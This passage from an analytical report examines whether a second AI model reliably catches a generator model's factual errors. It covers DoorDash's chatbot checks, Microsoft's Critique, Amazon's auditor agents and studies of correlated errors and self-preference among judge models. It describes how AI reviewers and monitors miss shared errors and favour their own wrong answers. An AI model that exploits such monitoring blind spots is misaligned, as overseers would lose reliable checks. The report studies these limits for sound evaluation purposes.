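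Microsoft averaged five runs for each question, but these may be five gradings of the same report. The DRACO paper used that method, and Microsoft says it followed the paper's protocol. If so, the runs measure how consistently GPT-5.2 grades, but not how much Researcher's reports vary between attempts. If the significance tests also treated each grading as a separate observation, they would overstate the strength of the evidence.

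The announcement doesn't report what share of errors the review misses or how much time it adds. DRACO reports average times for rival systems, from about four minutes for Perplexity with Opus 4.6 to 30 minutes for OpenAI's o3 tool. Users of such tools might not mind waiting another minute or two for a review, but those times don't show how long Claude's review takes.

### DoorDash's two-stage check

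DoorDash needed a check fast enough for a live conversation. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a support chatbot for Dashers, the contractors who deliver the company's orders. The chatbot briefly summarizes the problem, finds similar past cases, retrieves the help articles that resolved them and drafts a reply from those articles. Some drafts sounded right but didn't match the articles, often because the model had learned outdated or incorrect information about DoorDash in training.

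The engineers first tried a more sophisticated checking model, but it was too slow and too expensive. They replaced it with a two-stage check. In the first stage, a cheap program measures how similar the reply is in meaning to passages from the help articles. A reply that closely matches an article needs no further review.

If the match is poor, a language model checks whether the articles support the reply, whether the reply fits the conversation and whether it follows company policy. If the reply fails, the system can draft and check another, or transfer the Dasher to a human agent.

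This arrangement saves money because most replies are sound, but a reply can be similar in meaning to its source and still get a fact wrong. Suppose a help article gave Dashers five minutes to report a problem. A reply with "fifteen minutes" would match the article almost word for word, so it might never reach the evaluating model.

The misses from the two stages add up. Let a be the share of bad replies that pass the similarity check, and b the share of the remaining bad replies that the evaluating model passes:

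overall miss rate = a + (1−a)·b

If each stage missed 10%, the overall miss rate would be 19%. To keep the total to 10%, each stage could miss only about 5%.

DoorDash reported that the system reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. If the whole 90% reduction came from blocking bad replies, and the replacements added no new errors, the system would have missed 10% of hallucinations. That would have been an impressive result for a live product in 2024.

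But Jia and colleagues don't give the original error rate, the sample size or the counting method. They also don't report how many sound replies the check rejected. DoorDash had people read thousands of transcripts, and a team continued to review random samples, but the post doesn't show whether the 90% came from those reviews. If it came from the evaluating model's own flags instead, the count left out every error that model missed.

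The engineers called delay a notable drawback but didn't say how long it was. The Dasher has to wait for the draft and the check, and sometimes for another round of both. The engineers suggested handing difficult cases to human agents instead of retrying, since relatively few replies were bad.

### DoorDash's other 90%

In January 2026 DoorDash reported another 90% cut in hallucinations, this time from a different change. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* that human reviewers found problems in early versions of DoorDash's newer support chatbot. It had trouble handling the large number of records in its prompt, misread fields, and suggested policies that did not exist.

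The engineers added a layer that turns those records into a short, structured summary before the chatbot writes to the customer. Hallucinations in simulated conversations fell by 90%, and Warne and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to live service.

A second model helped develop this change, but it did not check the chatbot's answers before customers saw them. One model played the customer in simulated conversations, and another judged the finished conversations. For each known problem, DoorDash's engineers gave the judge a yes-or-no question, such as whether the chatbot had followed a given policy. They compared its answers with human labels and revised its prompt until precision and recall were high enough. DoorDash could then run more than 200 simulated conversations in under five minutes, and it used the same judge to monitor the live service after release.

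Warne and colleagues also say they trust a language model to judge a language model's mistakes because checking one narrow point is much easier than handling a support case, which involves many decisions. That argument also supports asking narrow questions in a live check, but it gives less support to asking a reviewer whether anything in an answer is false. They measured the judge's precision and recall but did not publish the figures.

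The two 90% cuts can't be combined into a 99% cut because they start from different versions of the chatbot, and the 2026 post doesn't establish whether the live check from 2024 is still in use. The later result suggests that an operator should examine the generator's input before adding a reviewer. A cleaner prompt may prevent many errors that a reviewer would otherwise have to catch, and it doesn't make the user wait for a verdict.

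### What mass-market assistants disclose

Microsoft describes Critique as a feature of Researcher, one part of Copilot. Its documents on Critique don't establish whether a second model checks ordinary Copilot chat answers. Even in Researcher, users can choose a report from GPT or Claude alone.

It is even less clear whether people who use Copilot at home have access to Critique. In *Microsoft keeps stripping features from free Copilot to push paid subscriptions*, Endicott (2026) reported in July that free Copilot was losing its Deep Research feature. Its replacement is a tool for Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers, which may or may not include Critique.

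Perplexity launched its own Model Council in February 2026. According to Thomson Reuters, the feature sends a question to Claude, GPT and Gemini models at the same time, and a fourth model combines their answers. Perplexity recommends it for cross-checking information when accuracy is critical, but includes it only in its top plans, which start at $200 a month. Because it is an optional extra, it isn't evidence that a second model checks Perplexity's ordinary answers.

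Perplexity also tells users they can go ahead with confidence where the models agree, which is good advice only if the models rarely make the same mistake.

It is unknown whether ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok or Meta AI uses a second model to check ordinary answers for factual error. The miss rate and delay of any such check are also unknown. OpenAI offers developers a grounding check for their own products, but may not use it in ChatGPT. Microsoft uses GPT and Claude in Critique, but OpenAI and Anthropic may run their own assistants differently.

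Users also can't tell for certain from using an assistant whether a second model checks its answers. A pause before an answer could mean that the assistant is searching, reasoning or waiting for a review. The check could also be invisible to users, so not seeing one isn't evidence that none exists.

### Health assistants

Amazon has described something closer to continuous review in Health AI, an assistant that answers patients' questions about symptoms, health records and prescriptions. The Next Web (2026) reported in March that Health AI consists of several agents, which are models set up for particular tasks. One talks to the patient, others handle specific clinical processes, and "auditor" agents review the conversations. Chain Store Age adds that the auditors work in real time, that "sentinel" agents watch over the system, and that cases can go to a human clinician.

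"In real time" could mean that the auditor holds each reply until it has checked it, or that it follows the conversation and raises an alarm after the patient has read the reply. If a patient asked whether to double a dose, the second design could correct bad advice but could not keep the patient from seeing it.

It is also unclear how much the auditors check for factual error rather than unsafe advice or breaches of policy. Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website* quotes a LinkedIn post that lists "inspectors auditors and judges" among the system's parts, but it isn't clear from those names what each part checks.

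Amazon tested Health AI on synthetic conversations about clinical safety, emergencies and compliance, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Health AI to Its Retail App*. The company also says that Health AI sends patients to a human whenever it is unsure about a clinical recommendation. That safeguard depends on the system recognising its own uncertainty, so it would not help with a confident mistake. An auditor might catch such a mistake, but we can't estimate from these descriptions how often it would do so or how long it would take. Amazon says that Health AI is not intended for diagnosis or treatment without the support of a care provider.

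OpenAI and Microsoft have also launched health assistants for the public, ChatGPT Health and Copilot Health. It is also unclear whether either has a second model check its answers. Microsoft's use of Critique in Researcher is not evidence that Copilot Health has a similar step.

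## How often do different models make the same mistake?

Researchers have used public tests to measure how often two models get the same question wrong. Most of these tests are multiple-choice, and none of the evidence comes from a live product.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose the generator and the reviewer each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the reviewer is wrong on 10% of the questions the generator gets wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer is wrong on 55% of those questions.

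The second figure follows from the definition of correlation. Give each model a 1 for every question it gets wrong and a 0 for every question it gets right, and let e₁ and e₂ be the two error rates. A score of this kind has variance e(1−e). The covariance of the two scores is P(both wrong) − e₁e₂, the amount by which joint errors exceed what independence would produce. The correlation, written φ (phi), is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances. Rearranging gives:

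P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + φ·√(e₁(1−e₁)e₂(1−e₂))

With both error rates at 0.1, the square root is 0.09. At φ = 0.5, the models are both wrong on 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5% of questions, which is 55% of the generator's 10%. When the two error rates are equal, the reviewer's share of the generator's errors is simply e + φ(1−e):

| Error correlation (φ) | Share of the generator's errors on which the reviewer is also wrong |
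|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 28% |
| 0.4 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 82% |

A more accurate reviewer helps even if the correlation stays the same. If the reviewer errs on only 5% of questions, the share of the generator's errors that it also makes falls from 55% to 38% at φ = 0.5. That share cannot exceed 50%, because this reviewer makes only half as many errors as the generator.

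### Wrong together, or wrong in the same way?

A reviewer can be wrong about a fact and still flag the generator's error. Suppose the generator again gives the power bank limit as 200 watt-hours instead of 160. The reviewer will pass the draft if its own answer is also 200, but will flag it if its answer is 150. That flag is correct even though the reason for it is wrong, and if the product lets the reviewer rewrite the draft, the reviewer will change 200 to 150, which is also incorrect.

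For a reviewer that works out its own answer and compares it with the draft, the miss rate is therefore a product of two numbers:

miss rate = P(reviewer wrong, given generator wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given both wrong)

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake, using data from two public leaderboards. On one, Stanford University's HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options.

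The other leaderboard belongs to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. There, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than expected by chance.

If φ is 0.5 and the matching rate is 60%, the reviewer in the example would endorse 33% of the generator's errors instead of 55%. If the matching rate were 87%, it would endorse 48%.

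How often models make the same mistake depends heavily on how many wrong answers are available. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave the same problems to four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. On the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition, which have numerical answers and no options to choose from, the panel's most common answer was wrong 57% of the time, but the four models never all gave the same wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with ten options per question, the most common answer was wrong about as often (54%), but all four models chose the same wrong option on 14% of questions.

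### Better models share more of their errors

In Kim and colleagues' data, more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong, even if they came from different developers. Their regression for HELM predicts that two models of average accuracy from different developers will give the same answer in about 60% of the cases where both are wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, it predicts about 74%. Sharing a developer adds only two percentage points.

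A shared developer and a shared base architecture matter more in the Hugging Face data, where together they add about 14 points, while the same increase in accuracy adds about five. That leaderboard includes many variants of the same open models, which probably explains the difference.

Different brand names are also weak evidence that two models are different. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

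More recent models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test of how well models pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The formula implies that when one of these judges is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. Because each pair has only two answers, two judges who are both wrong have picked the same one.

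Using a model from another company made little difference in that test. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families and found that the three most correlated pairs were all between models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

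Liu found a somewhat larger benefit from switching models. Repeated answers from one model had an average error correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.52 for different models in the Qwen family and 0.47 for models from different families. Most of the reduction could be achieved by switching to another model in the same family.

A much weaker reviewer's errors are more independent of the generator's, but that doesn't make it a better choice. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, and the small models were right about 66% of the time. If the generator is right 92% of the time, then by the formula a small model would be wrong on about 45% of the questions the generator got wrong, compared with 60% for another leading model. But the small model would also be wrong on about 33% of the questions the generator got right,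 compared with 3–4% for the leading model, so the operator would miss fewer errors but get roughly nine times as many false alarms.

### Why a judge overrates weaker models

Shared errors also distort the scores that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. A wrong answer is then marked correct if the grading model made the same mistake, and a right answer is marked wrong whenever the grading model missed that question.

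Take a judge that gets 90 of 100 questions right, and use it to mark a weaker and a stronger generator:

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Questions really answered correctly | 70 | 95 |
| Correct answers the judge rejects | −2 | −6 |
| Wrong answers the judge shares | +6 | +3 |
| Score from the judge | 74 | 92 |

The numbers are invented, but Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. A weaker generator makes many errors that the judge can share, and is seldom right where the judge is wrong. A stronger generator is often right where the judge is wrong, so the judge's errors lower its score more than they raise it. If the errors were independent, the weaker generator would score only about 64, because the judge would reject seven correct answers and make the same mistake on only about one. Scores were often inflated more for models from the judge's own developer.

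In a product, the second row of the table corresponds to false alarms and the third to missed errors. An operator who estimates the generator's accuracy from the reviewer's verdicts will therefore overestimate it if the generator is the weaker model. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pairing of generator and reviewer against answers known to be correct.

### How much is due to the questions?

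Kim and colleagues' 33% baseline assumes that all three wrong options are equally tempting, but test writers often include one that looks right. Suppose one wrong option attracts 75% of wrong answers and the other two attract 12.5% each. When two models that err independently are both wrong, they would then choose the same option 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 59% of the time, almost exactly the HELM figure.

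An operator still needs the raw matching rate, because it determines how many errors get through. The cause of the matches matters when choosing a reviewer, because if the questions themselves lead most models to the same wrong answer, replacing one reviewer with another will not help much.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered each question five times. For each pair of models, they matched every answer from one model with every answer from the other to the same question. They then excluded the pairings in which both answers were right and calculated the share of the rest in which both models gave the same wrong answer. Among four example pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, that share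 ranged from 2% to 47%.

They then compared the observed share with an expected one:

expected = [p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)] × h

excess = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' overall error rates. The fraction in brackets is the chance that both are wrong, given that at least one is. The factor h corrects for tempting wrong options by measuring how often two wrong answers from the other 36 models match on the same question, averaged over the questions.

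For example, if both models err 20% of the time and h is 60%, the expected share is 6.7%. An observed share of 20% would give an excess of 0.14. Tieman and Markou's averages were this size, so tempting options do not explain all the matching.

The correction for difficulty is less complete because the fraction in brackets uses overall error rates, as if every question were equally hard. Suppose two unconnected models each err on 40% of the harder half of a test and on none of the easier half. Their overall error rates are still 20%, but both are wrong in a quarter of the cases where at least one is, instead of the ninth expected if all questions were equally hard. With h at 60%, they would have an excess of 0.09 purely because some questions are harder than others. Part of the excess that Tieman and Markou measured could therefore come from differences in difficulty.

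Two other studies suggest that difficulty does not explain most of the correlation. Kohli tested nine models on sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and treated disagreement among those people as a sign of difficulty. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. If difficulty were the only cause, the correlation would have been 0.06, which Kohli estimated by shuffling each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by small models' errors, and adjusting for it barely changed the correlation between leading models on RewardBench (0.465 before, 0.467 after). But the questions that are hard for people or small models may not be the ones that are hard for leading models, so neither study rules out difficulty as the main explanation.

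Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which models fail together. They compared the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, using a file-compression program to detect shared patterns in the text. Excess agreement averaged 0.17 among the pairs with the most similar text and 0.09 among those with the least similar. Similarity of meaning did not predict shared failure in the same way. The method could help an operator shortlist reviewers without a set of marked answers. However, the relationship was modest, and they didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models improves a reviewer's results.

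### Colombian law and the limits of voting

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

That figure may not be directly comparable with the 60% on HELM. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two failing models would agree less often than that. For example, if 87% chose one option and 13% chose another, two failing models picked at random would match about 77% of the time, which is still more than twice the 33% expected by chance.

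A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not reliably select it. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote with the same average accuracy per model, about 75%, would have been right on roughly 98% of questions.

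The vote lost to the best model partly because of shared errors and partly because it gave Command R, which was right 58% of the time, the same weight as Gemini. The vote still scored about ten points higher than the average member and lost to only four of the 15. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) found a similar gap in *Wavering Oracles*, where a simple vote of seven older models scored 88.6% and the best model scored 95.3%. When they gave more weight to models with better records, the vote reached 96.2%, slightly above the best model. Setting those weights requires a set of questions with known answers.

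The same correlation limits what an operator gains from adding more reviewers. A standard formula converts n equally correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)φ)

By this measure, Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. If the correlation between judges (φ) stayed the same, adding more judges could never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

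### Why do models share errors?

**Shared training data** is the most obvious possible reason that different models make the same mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that training text inevitably contains errors and half-truths. Developers draw on much of the same public text, so their models can learn the same false statements and have the same gaps. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in which models referred to software components that don't exist. It found that 55% of the invented module names came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other inventions. The paper suggests incomplete training data as a likely reason, although it did not test this by changing the data.

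**Shared conventions** can lead models to the same answer even when they have the relevant knowledge. Liu examined the six GPQA questions that all four models got wrong in the same way. In one, every model gave a chemical energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. In another, every model linked a spectral line to its best-known source. A reviewer with the same habits would not object to these answers. In Kohli's study, the nine judges tended to see contradictions where people did not, which accounted for half of the cases in which all nine were wrong. In a grounding check, this tendency would lead the judges to raise the same false alarms rather than miss the same errors.

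**Features of the test** explain some of the agreement. In the Colombian test, the models tended to choose a specific option over "both" or "none of the above". Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, also found a preference for particular answer letters among 24 models, but this was mainly due to one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it is unlikely to explain why the strongest models agree.

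**Faulty answer keys** deserve more attention because they affect accurate models most. When the key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Suppose 3% of the labels on a two-option test are wrong, and two models each answer 5% of questions incorrectly, independently of each other. Their measured error correlation would be 0.33 instead of zero. With about 5% of labels wrong, two slightly more accurate models could reach the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured.

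The number of wrong labels in that test is unknown. Language models supplied some of the labels in the version of RewardBench that Hossain and colleagues used, so Kohli avoided it. Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of random label errors and found that reversing up to 10% of labels barely changed the correlation (from 0.208 to 0.226). But they ran that check on small models, which make so many errors that a few bad labels matter little.

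The other tests do contain faulty questions. Two of Liu's six shared errors were correct answers in a format the grader didn't accept, and the answer in moles was arguably also right. The panel's most common answer was right on only 37% of GPQA questions, which is surprisingly low for such strong models, so there may be more grading problems in the set. Among the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test, two required a document the models didn't have, one was ambiguous, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

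These explanations could all be true at once, and no study has measured how much each contributes. Because of faulty answer keys and tempting wrong options, the published correlations probably overstate how many factual errors two strong models share. Shared training data and conventions, however, would affect a live product as well as a test.

### Does this apply to written answers?

The main objection to this evidence is that agreement on multiple-choice tests may not show how often one model would miss another's error in a written answer. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, so two models that are both guessing will often match. They are less likely to match in written answers, which can be wrong in many more ways. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that none of three popular models gave the right title when asked for a researcher's dissertation. As a reviewer,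 one of these models would have endorsed another's answer only if both had arrived at the same false title.

Models' errors are also strongly correlated in some tests that aren't multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for repeated estimates from the same model. The models tended to miss in the same direction, so a second model would often have accepted an estimate that was too high or too low. On these questions, a second model would therefore be a poor check, though a more independent one than a second attempt by the first model.

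In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions. This is weaker evidence about factual error, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper gives a range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

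*HalluScore* reports how often pairs of models hallucinated on the same questions. The overlap reached 70% for two Qwen models, while GPT-5's overlap with most others was often below 35%. GPT-5's overlap is low partly because it makes fewer errors, so the low overlap doesn't show that GPT-5 would catch most of the other models' mistakes.

Kohli's test is multiple-choice, but it is the closest to a grounding check because its main task was the one entailment models perform, applied to pairs of sentences. Many of the pairs were ambiguous, but the correlation between models' errors was still about 0.3 on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Two models can misread the same passage in the same way, so giving the reviewer documents doesn't remove the risk of shared error.

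The Colombian study directly compared the two formats. Models that did well on the multiple-choice questions also tended to do well on the written ones (a rank correlation of 0.94), but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers. Multiple-choice results may therefore help in choosing between models, but they are a poor guide to how many errors a written answer contains.

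Reviewing is also a different task from answering. A reviewer can detect a contradiction or a wrong sum in a draft even when it couldn't have answered the question itself. It can also accept a persuasive but wrong draft on a question it would have answered correctly. The miss rate could therefore be lower or higher than these correlations imply, and measuring it requires testing reviewers on real drafts with known errors.

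## Does a different model catch errors the first would miss in its own work?

A different model often catches more errors than the first model finds in its own work, but the experiments leave it unclear whether this is because it is different or because it is a better reviewer. All of the evidence comes from controlled tests, and much of it concerns mathematics, code or medical images rather than everyday factual answers.

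### Is it easier to check a fact than to recall it?

A generator asked for the power bank limit with airline approval has to produce the figure 160. A reviewer only has to judge whether the draft's 200 is right. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call the difference between these abilities the factual *generation-verification gap*. They score generation by how often a model gives the correct answer. The verification score combines two rates, where α is the chance that a proposed answer is wrong:

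verification = (1−α) × (share of correct answers accepted) + α × (share of wrong answers rejected)

The gap is the verification score minus the generation score. Davidson and colleagues also use a stricter version, which subtracts the score a model would get by always giving the more likely verdict. This matters when errors are rare. The reviewer in the earlier example misses 30% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 10%, so it scores 89% when 5% of answers are bad. A reviewer that approved every answer would score 95% without catching any errors.

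Researchers trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to see how the gap between recognising and producing an answer arises. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers also declined faster than their ability to recognise them.

After being trained on a new answer to replace an old one, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both when checking. A reviewer model with this problem could give the current baggage rule when asked and still approve a draft that states the old one.

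Commercial models also had a gap between answering and checking. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. Averaged over share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, it rejected only 64% of false statements, compared with 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium made it accept more true statements (90% instead of 82%) but reject slightly fewer false ones (61%).

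These figures probably overstate how well self-review works, because Davidson and colleagues made the false statements by altering true ones. A model that wrongly gives a score as 98–91 may reject an altered score of 104–91 and still approve its own mistake. Adding a model from a second developer offered only partial protection. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score in 17% of cases, more than twice the rate expected if their errors were independent.

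Lu and colleagues found that review helped least on questions that depend on knowledge. A reviewer can check a completed Sudoku grid against the rules, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as answering the question. The finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the generation-verification gap. Knowledge tests like theirs are usually multiple-choice, so the generator may already be recognising an answer instead of recalling it.

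### Why would a model pass its own mistakes?

*Self-preference* is a judge model's tendency to favour its own output over equally good work by another model. It is easy to confuse with a lack of knowledge. A model that has wrongly learned that the limit is 200 watt-hours will write 200 and later approve it, even if it doesn't favour its own writing.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge model prefers its own bad answers because it wrote them or because it is poor at judging answers to those questions. They took questions where the judge had given the worse of two answers and measured how strongly it preferred its own. As a control, they replaced its answer with another model's bad answer to the same question and repeated the test. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control.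 Most of the time, the judge was poor at choosing between answers to that question, regardless of who wrote them.

Some favouritism remained, especially in larger models. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 percentage points. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) instead tested how models respond when offered a correction, already verified by a program, to their own draft. The four models tested showed little or no reluctance to accept it.

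The position of an error in the conversation can matter too. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open models without reasoning training the same error in two places, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. He defined the *blind spot* as:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in its own answer / success rate with the error in the user's message)

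The average blind spot was 64.5%, so the models recovered from an error in their own answer roughly a third as often as from an error in someone else's text. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Fresh-context review should help because the model receives the draft as someone else's text.

Presenting a model's errors as the user's may not help much with natural mistakes, however. When Tsui did this with errors that models had made unprompted, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct many of the rest.

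In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images and found that the models had a strong tendency to accept their own errors, even in fresh sessions. When reviewing their own answers, the models accepted 71% of the wrong ones. In a further experiment, each model judged the wrong answers of all six without being told which model wrote them, making 122,364 judgements in total.

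The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own, even after adjusting for how lenient each reviewer was and how hard each generator's errors were to spot. At those odds, a reviewer that passes half of other models' errors would pass 70–90% of its own.

A model may miss many of its own errors because it still believes the wrong answers. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the question again, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. The models also favoured their own correct answers, but the preference was on average 7 points stronger for wrong ones. Hiding the draft from the reviewer, as some designs do, would therefore leave many of these errors in place. The reviewer needs different knowledge or a source it can consult.

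### Self-review, same-family review and cross-family review

Lu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of the three kinds of reviewer. Their study covers 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, school mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science. For the main comparison, they used 21 models trained to follow instructions or reason.

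Keeping only the answers a reviewer accepted improved results most when the reviewer came from a different model family, and least when a model reviewed its own answers. More accurate reviewers accepted a larger share of the wrong answers written by themselves or by models in their own family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

Reasoning training widened the difference. The Qwen models became much better at solving problems and improved as reviewers of other families' answers, but they approved more of their own errors and gained less from self-review. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while writing, which leaves less for another check by the same model to find.

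They also compared the text of the models' solutions. Even reviewers from a different model family than the generator accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the generator's. Tieman and Markou got a different result for similarity of meaning, but they measured that similarity in replies to open-ended prompts, not in solutions to the test problems.

Some of the model families in this comparison were related. The study counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as two families, and its DeepSeek models were versions of Qwen retrained on DeepSeek's output. An unrelated reviewer could therefore help more than the study found.

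But the gain also depends heavily on the generator. The reviewer in the earlier example has a verifier gain of 3.3 points with a generator that is right 95% of the time, but 25 points with one that is right half the time. A strong model's self-review score covers only its own drafts, while its cross-family average includes drafts from many weaker generators, so some of the advantage of cross-family review may come from this difference.

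Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, avoided that problem by giving all the reviewers the same drafts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. It and two models from other families then reviewed those solutions. The last two columns below show what users would receive if a product withheld every flagged answer.

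| Reviewer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers flagged | Answers delivered | Share of delivered answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (self-review) | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 41 | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 72 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 98 | 47% |

Here the generator caught more of its own errors than either outside model did, but it also rejected a third of its own correct answers, so it shows no sign of favouring its own work. A product that withholds flagged answers would have a lower error rate with self-review than with either outside model, but would show users far fewer answers.

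When the generator revised flagged answers instead, one revision raised accuracy from 52% to 64% with gpt-oss-20b as the outside reviewer and to 58% with self-review, although the gap between the two could be chance. The outside reviewer's measured catch rate may also be too low, because Tanveer counted the 16% of its reviews that were unreadable as approvals. The weakest reviewer could solve almost none of the problems and approved nearly everything.

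### Song's test with 150 planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) studied longer pieces of work, which can contain several errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each of the 30, making 150 in total.

Claude then reviewed the work in the original conversation, in a second pass through that conversation, and in new sessions with and without the user's original request. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed the work with and without the request. Song ran each of the ten set-ups three times on all 30 pieces, for a total of 900 sessions, and excluded 30 sessions whose records were suspect and 14 failed calls.

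| Reviewer | Original request shown? | Planted errors found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 39.8% | 27.5% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 38.4% | 28.6% | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.3% | 29.2% | 0.29 |
| Claude, original conversation | Yes | 28.3% | 26.2% | 0.27 |
| Claude, new session | No | 27.1% | 31.5% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 24.9% | 30.6% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 23.9% | 34.2% | 0.27 |
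| Claude, second pass | Yes | 22.7% | 21.0% | 0.22 |
| Claude, new session | Yes | 21.8% | 27.4% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20.0% | 35.1% | 0.24 |

Even the best reviewer missed about 60% of the errors. Song compared each set-up's F1 with that of Claude in a new session without the request, which he calls cross-context review. Only Claude's second pass differed significantly, and it was worse. GPT-5.4's lead over cross-context review could therefore be chance, though the test doesn't show that the two are equally good. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

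Starting a new session made little difference on its own. Across all usable data, F1 was 0.286 in a new session and 0.271 in the original conversation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) had reported a clear benefit, but that result came from one of the three runs.

### What does a second review add?

Song next combined the errors found by pairs of reviews. One fresh-context review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-context reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The 14-point difference was significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 22 points.

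In the run used for this comparison, however, GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself, as many as Claude found in two reviews. It is therefore better to compare the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces for which Song had complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference of about four percentage points that was not significant. A strong outside reviewer used twice might do nearly as well as a mixed pair.

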